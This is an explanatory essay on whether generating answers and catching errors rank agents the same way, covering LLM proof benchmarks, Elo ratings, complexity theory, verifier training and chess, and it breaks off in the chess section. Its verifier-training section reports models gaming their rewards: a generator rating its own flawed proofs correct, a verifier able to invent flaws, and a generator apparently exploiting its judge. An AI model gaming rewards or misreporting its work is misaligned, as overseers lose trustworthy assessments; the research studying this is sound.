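# Is intelligence a single ordering when the skill of finding answers and the skill of finding errors come apart?

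## What does it mean to say that one agent is more intelligent than another?

People call one person, chess program, language model or team more intelligent than another, much as they call one person taller than another. Height ranks everyone in a single order. Intelligence covers several skills, including finding answers and finding errors in answers, so it gives a single ordering only if the rankings by each skill are similar enough.

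Suppose agent A solves 80 out of 100 hard problems and finds the error in 50 out of 100 wrong solutions. Agent B solves only 60 of the same problems but finds the error in 75 of the same wrong solutions. It is natural to ask what the job is before deciding which agent is more intelligent, but people use "more intelligent" as though they didn't need to know the job.

A and B are invented, but pairs like them exist. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on writing mathematical proofs and on judging proofs that models had written. On 31 doctoral-exam-level problems that appear in both halves of the test, Claude-Opus-4.8 scored 51 out of 100 for its own proofs and GLM-5.2 scored 36, but GLM-5.2 was better at catching invalid proofs, with 58% against 47%.

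### Generation, verification and critique

Generation means producing a candidate answer, such as a move, a proof, a program or a hypothesis. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures it by the pass rate. A model attempts each problem 64 times, and its score is the share of correct attempts, averaged over all the problems.

Verification means judging whether a candidate answer is correct, with or without saying why. Critique is harder because the critic has to find the fault and state it. A checker can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason, and language models do so fairly often. Kong and colleagues graded their models' judgments twice, once on the verdict alone and once on whether the explanation also matched what expert mathematicians had found. Under the stricter grading, the share of invalid proofs that the models caught fell by 12.3 percentage points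 on average.

A checker can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. Suppose A and B each check 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones and, for simplicity, that whenever they reject a wrong answer they also identify the real error.

| | A accepts | A rejects | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct answers | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
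| 100 wrong answers | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |

Both agents accept 90% of correct answers (the true positive rate, or TPR). A rejects 50% of wrong answers and B rejects 75% (the true negative rate, or TNR), and these rates are their critique scores. If B had accepted only 60% of correct answers, its higher TNR would be much weaker evidence that it is better at finding errors, since it might just be more inclined to reject any answer, right or wrong.

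Plain accuracy can hide all this. If 90% of the answers are correct, a checker that accepts everything gets 90% of its verdicts right, even though it catches no errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which is 50% for the checker that accepts everything, 70% for A and 82.5% for B.

On the matched problems, Claude-Opus-4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs and GLM-5.2 only 82%, so some of GLM-5.2's success at catching errors probably comes from general strictness. Strictness doesn't explain all of it, because GLM-5.2 still leads, 68 to 63, on a score that combines the rates of accepting valid proofs and catching errors. The matched set holds only 91 proofs, but the models' rankings reverse in the same way on the full set of 888.

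Whether models are better at accepting valid work or at rejecting invalid work seems to depend heavily on what they are checking. In the main results of Kong and colleagues, all 11 models were better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones. In *VerifierBench* (2026), where models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents, all 19 models showed the opposite pattern, rejecting between 79% and 96% of the invalid work but accepting only 21% to 70% of the valid work. On one group of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol rejected every attack but accepted just 23% of the good solutions.

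### Total and partial orders

A total order is a ranking that is transitive and complete. Transitive means that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z. Complete means that any two agents can be ranked against each other, with ties allowed. A partial order is also transitive but need not be complete, so it may leave some pairs unranked. Mathematicians call such pairs incomparable.

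D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss this problem for "healthier than" in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. If one person has a strong heart and bad joints, and another has the reverse, it is not obvious that either is healthier overall. "More intelligent than" looks like the same sort of comparison, with finding answers and finding errors in place of heart and joints.

Some comparisons are still easy. Suppose a third agent, C, scores 85 on generation and 60 on critique. C beats A on both skills, so C dominates A, meaning it is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one. Few people would deny that C is more intelligent than A, as far as these skills go. But C does not dominate B, who is still the better critic, and neither A nor B dominates the other.

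A and B are incomparable, not tied. If they were tied, anything better than A would also be better than B. C is better than A by any standard, but the scores still don't place C above B. The scores therefore don't justify ranking such a pair "joint second".

The share of pairs that dominance can rank also falls quickly as the list of skills grows. With two unrelated skills, one agent is better at both in half of all pairs, but with ten, one agent is better at all of them in only one pair in 512. Real skills tend to go together (the statistical dimension they share is called the general factor), which makes dominance much more likely.

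### Elo ratings always produce a ranking

Readers may object that chess and AI leaderboards rank everybody without difficulty. Most of these leaderboards use Elo ratings or something close to them. An Elo rating is a number fitted to a player's wins and losses so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the ratings are r₁ and r₂, the first player's predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means about a 76% chance. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise.

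The Elo system gives each player a single number, so it always produces a total order, even when the results contain a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports such a cycle among three Go programs: Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. The Elo ratings placed the policy version first, the value version second and Zen third, and so predicted the wrong winner for two of the three pairings.

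*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) shows that cycles also make the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Even without a cycle, the ratings can put players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) give a three-player example in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. The first player beats each of the others 51% of the time, while the second beats the third 99% of the time. The first player is the strongest head to head, but the second wins far more games overall and gets the higher rating.

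Elo still often predicts games well. But an Elo table is not evidence that a single ordering of ability exists, because the method would produce a single ranking either way.

### Gaps, imperfect correlations and rank reversals

People who argue that finding answers and finding errors "come apart" may mean any of three things, and their arguments go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

People who say the two skills "come apart" may mean that some agent is worse at finding errors than at finding answers, as A is, scoring 50 on the first and 80 on the second. Such a gap alone doesn't rule out a single ordering. If every agent scored exactly 30 points lower at finding errors than at finding answers, the ranking would be the same on both skills.

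It is also hard to tell whether a gap between the two skills is real. A solved 80% of some problems and found 50% of some errors, but with easier errors the 50% might have been 95%. Calling A worse at critique than at solving requires a common scale of difficulty for problems and errors, which rarely exists. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares the evaluation of AI agents to a pentathlon in which one event counts baskets and another measures speed. Each event can rank the athletes, but baskets can't be converted into seconds. Using the same problems for both tests, as Kong and colleagues did with their 31, helps only somewhat, because the difficulty of an error depends on who made it. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models' mistakes are easier to detect than strong models'.

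Comparing the size of gaps has the same problem. If an agent D scores 60 on generation and 40 on critique, its gap is 20 points and A's is 30, so critique seems to fall further behind as agents improve. But both gaps disappear if the critique scores are put on a different scale that keeps their order but turns 40 into 60 and 50 into 80. The psychologist Geoff Loftus made this point in 1978. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use it to show how experimenters can draw false conclusions about forgetting and ageing from differences that a change of scale would remove.

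People who say the two skills come apart may also mean that they are imperfectly correlated, so that good generators tend to be good critics, but only roughly. This is weaker evidence against a single ordering than it looks. Two noisy tests of the same skill also correlate imperfectly, and so do two positive scores where one is the square of the other, although they rank everybody identically. A high correlation doesn't guarantee a single ordering either. If the two scores follow the usual bell-shaped joint distribution, a correlation of 0.8 still means that the two skills rank about one pair of agents in five in opposite orders, and at 0.9 it is about one in seven.

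Rank reversal means that A beats B at generation and B beats A at critique. It is the only one of these claims that threatens a single ordering. Rescaling either set of scores cannot undo the reversal as long as better performance still gets a higher number. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general result that a change of scale can remove a difference between lines that don't cross, but cannot uncross lines that do.

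Psychologists use state-trace analysis to test whether a single ability can explain two scores. If one ability drives both scores, and more of it never lowers either, then the points on a plot of one score against the other must lie on a single rising curve. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* (Jarvis, Keage and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to the ability to infer what other people think and feel. It replotted two well-known studies in which some groups did worse on one kind of task but not on the other. In both, the groups fitted one rising curve within the margin of error, so the results were no longer evidence for two abilities. In the paper's own data from 114 older adults, the points clearly did not fit a single rising curve.

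On such a plot, A and B are two points on a falling line. The reversal is real only if the differences on both skills are larger than the noise. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* also mentions that points off the curve may mean there are two abilities, or may mean that a score doesn't always rise with ability. Acceptance of correct answers may be such a score. GPT-5.5-xhigh, the best prover that Kong and colleagues tested, rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about matters such as conventional omissions. The far weaker Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected 17. That looks like a reversal in skill, but a single ability combined with stricter standards could also produce it. Rejection rates for wrong answers are better evidence, provided acceptance rates for correct answers are reported beside them.

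### Three possible answers

Dominance settles only that C ranks above A. Three full rankings of A, B and C are consistent with this: B, C, A; C, B, A; and C, A, B. Finding a total order is therefore never difficult. The dispute is over whether anything makes one of them the correct one.

One answer is that there is a single true ordering, so one of the three rankings is right and the scores for generation and critique are imperfect measures of the same quantity. The best-known formal version comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and give each agent one number. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) proves that no single environment can serve as the test, because for any agent one can build another that ignores everything it observes, replays the first agent's recorded actions and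 earns the same reward there. Combining results from many environments requires weights, and the choice of weights needs its own defence. D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour a softer version for words like "healthier", on which one of any two people is at least as healthy as the other, but it may be vague which.

Another answer is that intelligence is only a partial order. On this view, the only ranking to report is that C is more intelligent than A. A careful speaker asked to compare A and B would give both scores for each, without saying that either is more intelligent.

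The remaining answer is that the ordering depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants a proof of an open problem, and has a reliable way to check proofs, should hire A before B. A journal editor who needs submissions checked for errors should hire B. Each of the three rankings is then correct for some job, and "more intelligent" means "more intelligent for a particular purpose".

Evidence can at least partly decide between these answers. If the reversals shrink or vanish when researchers retest the same agents on longer tests with fresh questions, a single ordering looks right. If the reversals persist, defenders of a single ordering need a reason to prefer one way of combining the two scores over the others. If they have none, the choice between the other two answers depends on whether specifying the job is enough to determine which agent would do it better.

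## Why can the best finder of answers fail to be the best finder of errors?

Finding an answer takes far more work than checking one on some questions, while on others the hard part is finding the error. An agent could therefore be strong at one skill and weak at the other. The two skills still have a lot in common, since both need knowledge of the subject and a natural way to check an answer is to solve the problem again.

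### Some answers are hard to find and easy to check

A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that follows existing links and visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed trip through 20 points is easy, because you only have to confirm that each point appears once and that the 20 links exist. Finding such a trip can be very hard. There are about 60 million billion possible round trips through 20 points, and in a network with few links, perhaps only one of them works. Clever methods avoid trying most of the possibilities, but in the worst cases the time every known method needs still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of points.

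P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that NP contains problems outside P. If so, finding Hamiltonian cycles is one of those problems, because a quick way to do it would give a quick way to solve everything in NP. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls generation "provably harder" than checking for many problems, which is a little strong, because for Hamiltonian cycles the proof depends on P and NP being different.

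A good example came in July 2026, when the Jacobian conjecture turned out to be false. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return a list of the same length, computing each entry with a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches volumes near each point. Near any point where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends different points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the original.

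Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. Alpöge had found it with the language model Fable 5. With u standing for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

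A patient student can confirm all this with pen and paper. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Finding the map was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could have over a thousand non-constant coefficients, all of which have to vanish, while each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

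### Finding an error can mean generating something

The Jacobian conjecture was a candidate answer, the claim that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be undone. Alpöge's map is a counterexample to that claim, so its discovery shows that both generation and critique can be hard. The only easy part was confirming the counterexample once somebody had written it down.

Software works the same way. Suppose a programmer claims that a program sorts every list correctly. A critic who disagrees needs a list that the program gets wrong. Anybody can confirm the failure by running the program once, but the critic has to produce the list first, which is generation. The search can be enormous, because a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs and may fail on only one of them. Reading the code narrows the search, but the critic still has to come up with a failing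 input, which wasn't in the answer.

How hard it is to find an error depends largely on whether the answer claims that something exists or that something holds in every case. One example is enough to prove the first kind of claim and to refute the second. If somebody presents a Hamiltonian cycle, a critic only has to check its links. If somebody wrongly says that a network has no Hamiltonian cycle, the critic has to find one, which is the same hard problem that the person generating answers faced.

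The distinction between P and NP therefore doesn't imply that critique is the easier skill in general, or that different agents must be best at the two skills. (The section on oversight covers the dispute over whether people can rely on evaluation being easier when they oversee AI.) Complexity theory describes how the difficulty of a problem's hardest cases grows with its size, for any solver. It predicts a gap in difficulty between the two jobs, but a gap that affects everybody is compatible with a single ranking. When checking is mechanical, all competent agents will check almost perfectly, so there is nothing to rank. If refuting a claim takes a creative search, the best generators may well be the best critics too. Rank reversals seem most likely between these extremes, in long proofs, plans and arguments, where no mechanical check exists and one bad step can be easy to miss among a hundred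 good ones.

### Checking an answer by solving the problem again

The best reason to expect a single ranking is that a checker can often just solve the problem and compare results. Suppose it accepts an answer only if it gets the same one. Let q be the chance that the checker solves the problem correctly. Let c be the chance that, when the checker and the original answer are both wrong, they are wrong in the same way. If the checker's success doesn't depend on whether the original answer was right, then

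TPR = q and TNR = 1 − (1 − q)c.

The checker accepts a correct answer whenever its own solution is correct, and accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose the chance that a checker's wrong solution repeats that mistake, c, is 0.1. A checker that solves 60% of problems (q = 0.6) then accepts 60% of correct answers and rejects 96% of wrong ones. A checker that solves 80% accepts 80% and rejects 98%. Both rates rise with q, so if c is the same for everyone, the better solver is always the better checker.

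But c isn't the same for every checker. An agent that checks its own work tends to repeat its mistakes. If its c is 0.9, the agent that solves 60% of problems rejects only 64% of its wrong answers. An outsider that solves 50% of the problems but makes different mistakes might have a c of 0.1, and it would reject 95% of the first agent's wrong answers. The weaker solver is much better at catching these errors, though it also rejects more correct answers.

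Solving the problem again also works best when there is a single short answer to compare, since two correct proofs of a theorem can look completely different, and so can two good plans. If two short answers differ, the comparison shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while a critique has to locate it. The section on language models' measured skills discusses how often they check by solving again.

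### How much a check improves the answers

Suppose an agent generates many answers, a share p of them correct, and a checker throws out the ones it rejects. Correct answers that pass make up p·TPR of the original total. Wrong answers that pass make up (1 − p)(1 − TNR). The accuracy of the answers that pass is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)).

Suppose a new agent, E, gets 60% of answers right and another, F, gets 40%. Both accept 90% of correct answers, but E rejects 20% of wrong ones and F rejects 80%. The table shows what happens to 100 answers under each arrangement.

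| Who answers | Who checks | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | nobody | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| F | nobody | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| E | E | 54 | 32 | 63% |
| F | F | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| E | F | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| F | E | 36 | 48 | 43% |

E is more accurate than F when nobody checks the answers, but less accurate when each agent checks its own. Accuracy is highest when E answers and F checks, and swapping their roles cuts it in half. Which agent is better therefore depends on how the work is organised.

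The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. A check multiplies the odds by TPR / (1 − TNR). E's answers start at 1.5 to 1 and F's at 0.67 to 1. A check by E multiplies the odds by only 1.125, while a check by F multiplies them by 4.5.

The better generator can still come out ahead when both agents check their own answers, even if the other agent is the better critic. In the previous section's example, A solves 80% of the problems and B 60%, while A rejects 50% of wrong answers and B 75%. The odds that A's answer is right start at 4 to 1, and its checks multiply them by 1.8, which gives 7.2 to 1, or 88%. B's odds start at 1.5 to 1, and its checks multiply them by 3.6, which gives 5.4 to 1, or 84%. B's checks multiply the odds by twice as much, but A stays ahead because its starting odds are about 2.7 times B's. The best result, about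 94%, again comes from having A answer and B check.

The 87% for E and F together may be too high, because it assumes that F catches E's mistakes as easily as its own, and stronger models' mistakes tend to be harder to detect. If F caught only 55% of E's mistakes, the pair would reach 75%, no better than F alone.

Accuracy also leaves out unanswered questions. When the agents check themselves, E gives 54 correct answers and 32 wrong ones, while F gives 36 correct answers and 12 wrong ones and leaves 52 questions blank. F is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than 0.9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is plausible for a pharmacist, but less so for someone brainstorming titles.

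If F tries again after each rejection, no problem is left blank, but the share of correct answers depends on why F fails. If every attempt at every problem has a 40% chance of success, F accepts an answer after about two attempts on average, and 75% of its final answers are correct. If F instead always solves the same 40% of the problems and never solves the rest, retrying doesn't help, because F eventually accepts a wrong answer to each problem it can't solve, and its final accuracy falls back to 40%.

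Checking each step can help far more than checking only the finished answer. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a generator gets each one right half the time. It will produce a correct solution about once in a million tries. If it can retry each step until a perfect checker accepts it, it will reach a correct solution after about 40 step attempts on average. A generator that gets 90% of steps right but has no checker finishes correctly only 12% of the time. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that an imperfect, learned checker can also give this kind of exponential boost, provided the generator has at least some minimum chance of getting each next step right.

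### A model can learn to check without learning to solve

Training can separate the two skills even when one model has both. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove this for a case in which separating them looks impossible. A reward model is a program that scores answers, usually so that developers can train a language model on the scores. An implicit reward model takes its score from the language model's own probabilities:

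r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Here x is the problem, y is an answer and β is a positive constant. The model produces y with probability π_ref(y|x) before training and π(y|x) after it. An answer's score is high if training has made the model more likely to produce it. So teaching the model to score correct answers highly would seem to require teaching it to produce them.

Razin and colleagues call a model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer to a problem at least δ higher than every wrong one. They prove that a model can be such a verifier even if training has multiplied its chance of producing a correct answer by at most e^(δ/β).

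If we multiply only the correct answers' probabilities by e^(δ/β), then scale all the probabilities down by a common factor so that they sum to one, each correct answer scores exactly δ more than each wrong one. The scaling doesn't affect this gap because it lowers every score for that problem by the same amount. But if the chance of a correct answer was one in a billion and e^(δ/β) is 10, the new chance is at most one in 100 million. The model now separates right from wrong perfectly and would still need about 100 million attempts to produce a correct answer.

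The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that ordinary training leads to them, so Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on 1,000 networks of 10 points, each paired with one real cycle and one ordering of the points that wasn't a cycle. On 200 new networks, the trained model scored the real cycle higher 99.3% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They then asked it to produce a cycle for each of the 1,200 networks, one attempt per network, and it failed every time.

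Zero successes in 1,200 attempts doesn't prove that the model had learned nothing about finding cycles, because a success rate of one in 400 could go undetected. Choosing between a right and a wrong route is also easier than judging a single route. Still, the gap between 99.3% and roughly zero is far too large for these points to explain.

Pythia became a good checker and a useless solver. With plain facts, a model can instead become a good solver and a poor checker. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. At first the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it, much as people recognise a name before they can recall it. When the researchers rewrote the training sentences with different answers, the models switched to producing the new answers but went on confirming the old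 ones too, probably because no training sentence had stated that the old answers were wrong. Real-world updates often leave this out as well. A news report that a company has a new chief executive doesn't always add that the old one has left.

Results from training on reasoning problems are more mixed. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for solving the problems and the other only for judging correctly whether its own solutions were right. They then tested all the copies on six mathematics benchmarks and on judging another model's solutions.

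| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve improved judgment little or not at all in the 1.5B model and worsened it in the 3B model. Learning to check made the models about as good at solving as direct training did. This is good evidence that the skills can develop separately, but weak evidence for rank reversals, because in the two smaller models the copy that learned to check was better at both skills. Each 7B copy was better than the other at one skill, but by less than one point. Training to solve also improved the 7B model's judgment almost as much as training to check did, so the separation may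 shrink as models grow.

Checking probably helps with solving because a solver has many chances to notice its own mistakes during a long solution. Chen and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 insert errors into half-finished solutions and then having the models complete them. The model that had learned to check recovered from the errors more often than the one that had learned to solve.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, found something closer to a reversal when they challenged models' answers to science questions. On a chemistry test, a 4B model trained with rewards for correct final answers got 56.0% right at first and 54.5% after a challenge. Another copy, which was also given extra reward for correcting wrong answers and penalized for abandoning correct ones, started lower, at 50.5%, but rose to 61.0%. Some of that rise may come from a separate model that read the exchange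 and chose the final answer. Responding well to a challenge also differs slightly from critique, because it includes standing by a correct answer.

### Training a checker and a solver against each other

If learning to solve problems doesn't reliably teach a model to check solutions, developers can train a separate checker and use it to train the solver. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians first scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained a verifier to list the problems in each proof and predict its score. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

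A verifier could earn full marks under this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and making up the flaws. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by its rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier produced those quality ratings itself, so 0.96 may be too high. Even so, the verifier got better at critique without getting better at verification, which suggests that these two skills are also separable.

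The researchers then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When they asked it to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they split the reward, giving a weight of 0.76 to the proof and 0.24 to an honest and accurate self-assessment. A correct proof with a well-argued self-assessment scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the generator properly identifies its flaws and 0 if it rates the proof perfect. When the generator can't solve a problem, it therefore gets the most reward by identifying what is wrong with its attempt.

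The generator and the verifier drive each other's training. The generator is rewarded for whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong proofs whose flaws the verifier misses. Better generators therefore produce proofs that are harder to check, and these become the verifier's next training material. To label them, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and used meta-verification to discard flaws that weren't real. A proof got a low score if enough of the remaining analyses agreed on that score, and full marks if no real flaw turned up. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced the human experts.

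The final model both wrote and checked proofs, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. So a single model could learn both skills, though each had needed its own training signal. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) also reports that a solver gained skill from a checker. The solver learned to revise its answers using feedback from a checker that stayed fixed, and its first attempts, made before any feedback, improved by about 30% in relative terms.

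The most accurate judge of finished answers isn't always the best source of rewards for training, though, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found. One generator learned from a judge with special training and reached a rating of 803, but fell to 501 by step 460. At the same step, a generator that learned from the same judge without that special training was at 542. The first generator may have learned to get high rewards from its judge without giving better answers.

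In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on the DeepSeek method but dropped the reward for self-assessment. They trained two specialists from a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One, called RL, learned to write proofs by reinforcement, and the other, SFT, learned by imitating 414,890 examples, more than half of which were judgments of proofs. On 30 hard problems, RL's complete system scored 180 out of 210 points, compared with 165 for SFT's and 162 for the general model's. RL also did slightly better than SFT, by 135 points to 127, when each wrote 128 first attempts per problem and RL picked the best.

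The researchers then had each of the three models check the same 300 proofs, eight times per proof, and counted a proof as accepted only if all eight judgments gave it full marks. A jury of three other language models decided which proofs were correct. The last column is calculated from the reported rates using the formula for accuracy after a check, with p at about 0.41.

| Checker | TPR | TNR | Accuracy of accepted proofs |
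|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 77.2% | 68.4% | 63% |
| RL | 35.8% | 87.6% | 67% |
| SFT | 30.9% | 95.5% | 83% |
| RL and SFT, both unanimous | 18.7% | 98.9% | 92% |

RL was the best prover, but SFT rejected more of the wrong proofs. This reversal is tentative, since the margins of error on the two rejection rates overlap and SFT also rejected slightly more of the correct proofs. The table shows more clearly that even the ranking of checkers depends on the job. By balanced accuracy, the general model is the best checker with 73%, and the strict pair is the worst with 59%. Moshkov and colleagues still chose the strict pair, because in their system accepting a wrong proof ends the search for a better one, whereas rejecting a correct proof usually only causes a delay.

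SFT and RL worked well as a pair because they made different mistakes. SFT alone accepted eight wrong proofs. RL rejected six of them, while the general model would have rejected only two. The two proofs that RL also accepted got full marks from all three models in all 24 judgments. One had a minor formal gap, but the other relied on an invalid step, and an explicit counterexample refutes its result.

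The same thing happened at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the system scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Its own checkers and the outside jury had both estimated a score of about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave each of those proofs one point.

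## What does chess show about proposing moves and refuting them?

Wrong reasoning is much easier to detect in chess than in proofs, where several language models can accept the same mistaken proof. Programs called chess engines judge most positions far better than people do, so a researcher can use them to check a player's reasoning line by line, where a line is a sequence of moves and replies. Chess notation is short enough that somebody can write down every line a player considers while thinking aloud. Elo ratings measure each player's strength.

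To refute a chess move, a critic has to find a strong reply, so refuting moves takes generation just as proposing them does. If the skills of finding answers and finding errors go together anywhere, they should in chess.

### How engines propose, evaluate and refute moves

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move (the policy) and an expected result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win (the value). The policy proposes moves and the value evaluates positions, both without looking ahead.

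Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, describe how AlphaZero then searches for refutations. The search follows one line after another from the current position. At each step it takes the move with the highest total of

Q + C · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and P is the policy's probability for it. N is the number of times the search has visited the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this move there. C sets how much the search explores. At the end of each line, the network evaluates the new position, and the search averages the result into every move that led there. A promising move gets many visits at first. If one of those visits finds a strong reply, the move's Q falls and later visits go to other moves.

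AlphaZero uses the same network to suggest the opponent's replies, so it can overlook a refutation for the same reason that it would fail to propose it. Suppose the opponent has an ordinary reply, whose value for the opponent stays at 0.2, and a brilliant one, which counts as 0 until the search tries it. With C set to 1, if the policy gives the brilliant reply a probability of 10% and the ordinary one 90%, the search first tries the brilliant reply after about 17 visits to the position. If the policy gives it only 0.1%, the search first tries it after about 42,000 visits. AlphaZero can visit the position on the board that many times within a second, but it will rarely do so for a position several moves deep.

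Stockfish, an open-source engine, uses an older method called alpha-beta search, which saves work by relying on refutations. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds a reply that wins a knight for the opponent. It can drop the second move without examining the other replies, because the opponent could choose that one. Stockfish also cuts short its search of many lines that look unpromising, and occasionally this discards the right move.

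Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, which is a score of 57%, or a lead of about 52 rating points. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, AlphaZero stayed ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish outscored it only with 30 times as long to think. Better proposals and evaluations made up for a search a thousand times slower, though the two engines ran on different hardware.

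But AlphaZero still needs its search. According to Zahavy and colleagues, it is about 1,000 rating points weaker when it simply plays its policy's preferred move. By the Elo formula, AlphaZero without search would score about 0.3% against AlphaZero with it.

Since then the two designs have converged. Stockfish's developers replaced its handwritten evaluation rules with a neural network, and for version 18, released in January 2026, they reported speeds of over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. For version 19, also from 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish, which now wins most engine championships, combines a very fast search for refutations with evaluations learned from a rival that searches far fewer positions. Programmers can thus improve one part of an engine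 separately by borrowing from another engine, although the finished engine gets a single rating.

### Masters refute more of their own plans

In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked 22 players, from strong club players to grandmasters, to think aloud while choosing a move. Cowley (2016) recounts in *Chess Masters’ Hypothesis Testing in Games of Dynamic Equilibrium* that the best players considered about as many moves as the others and looked no further ahead. But they were much better at remembering positions. After looking at a board for two to fifteen seconds, masters recalled where 93% of the pieces had been, while strong club players recalled 51%. Many psychologists concluded that masters win mainly because they recognise familiar patterns, which bring good moves to mind.

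Fast chess supports this view. Blitz players have about five seconds per move, so they have little time to look for refutations. Yet Cowley cites a finding that blitz results share 81% of their variance with ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Even with a correlation that high, about one pair of players in seven would rank in opposite orders on the two measures, as explained in the first section, and some of those reversals will be noise.

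Earlier experiments had found that people tend to look for evidence that supports their own ideas, and the psychologist Fenna Poletiek had argued that trying to refute one's own best guess may not make sense. Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, suspected that experts could refute their own ideas. They recruited 20 members of the Irish Chess Union: ten experts with a mean rating of 2240 and ten experienced novices with a mean of 1509. With a gap that large, an expert is expected to score about 98.5% of the points against a novice.

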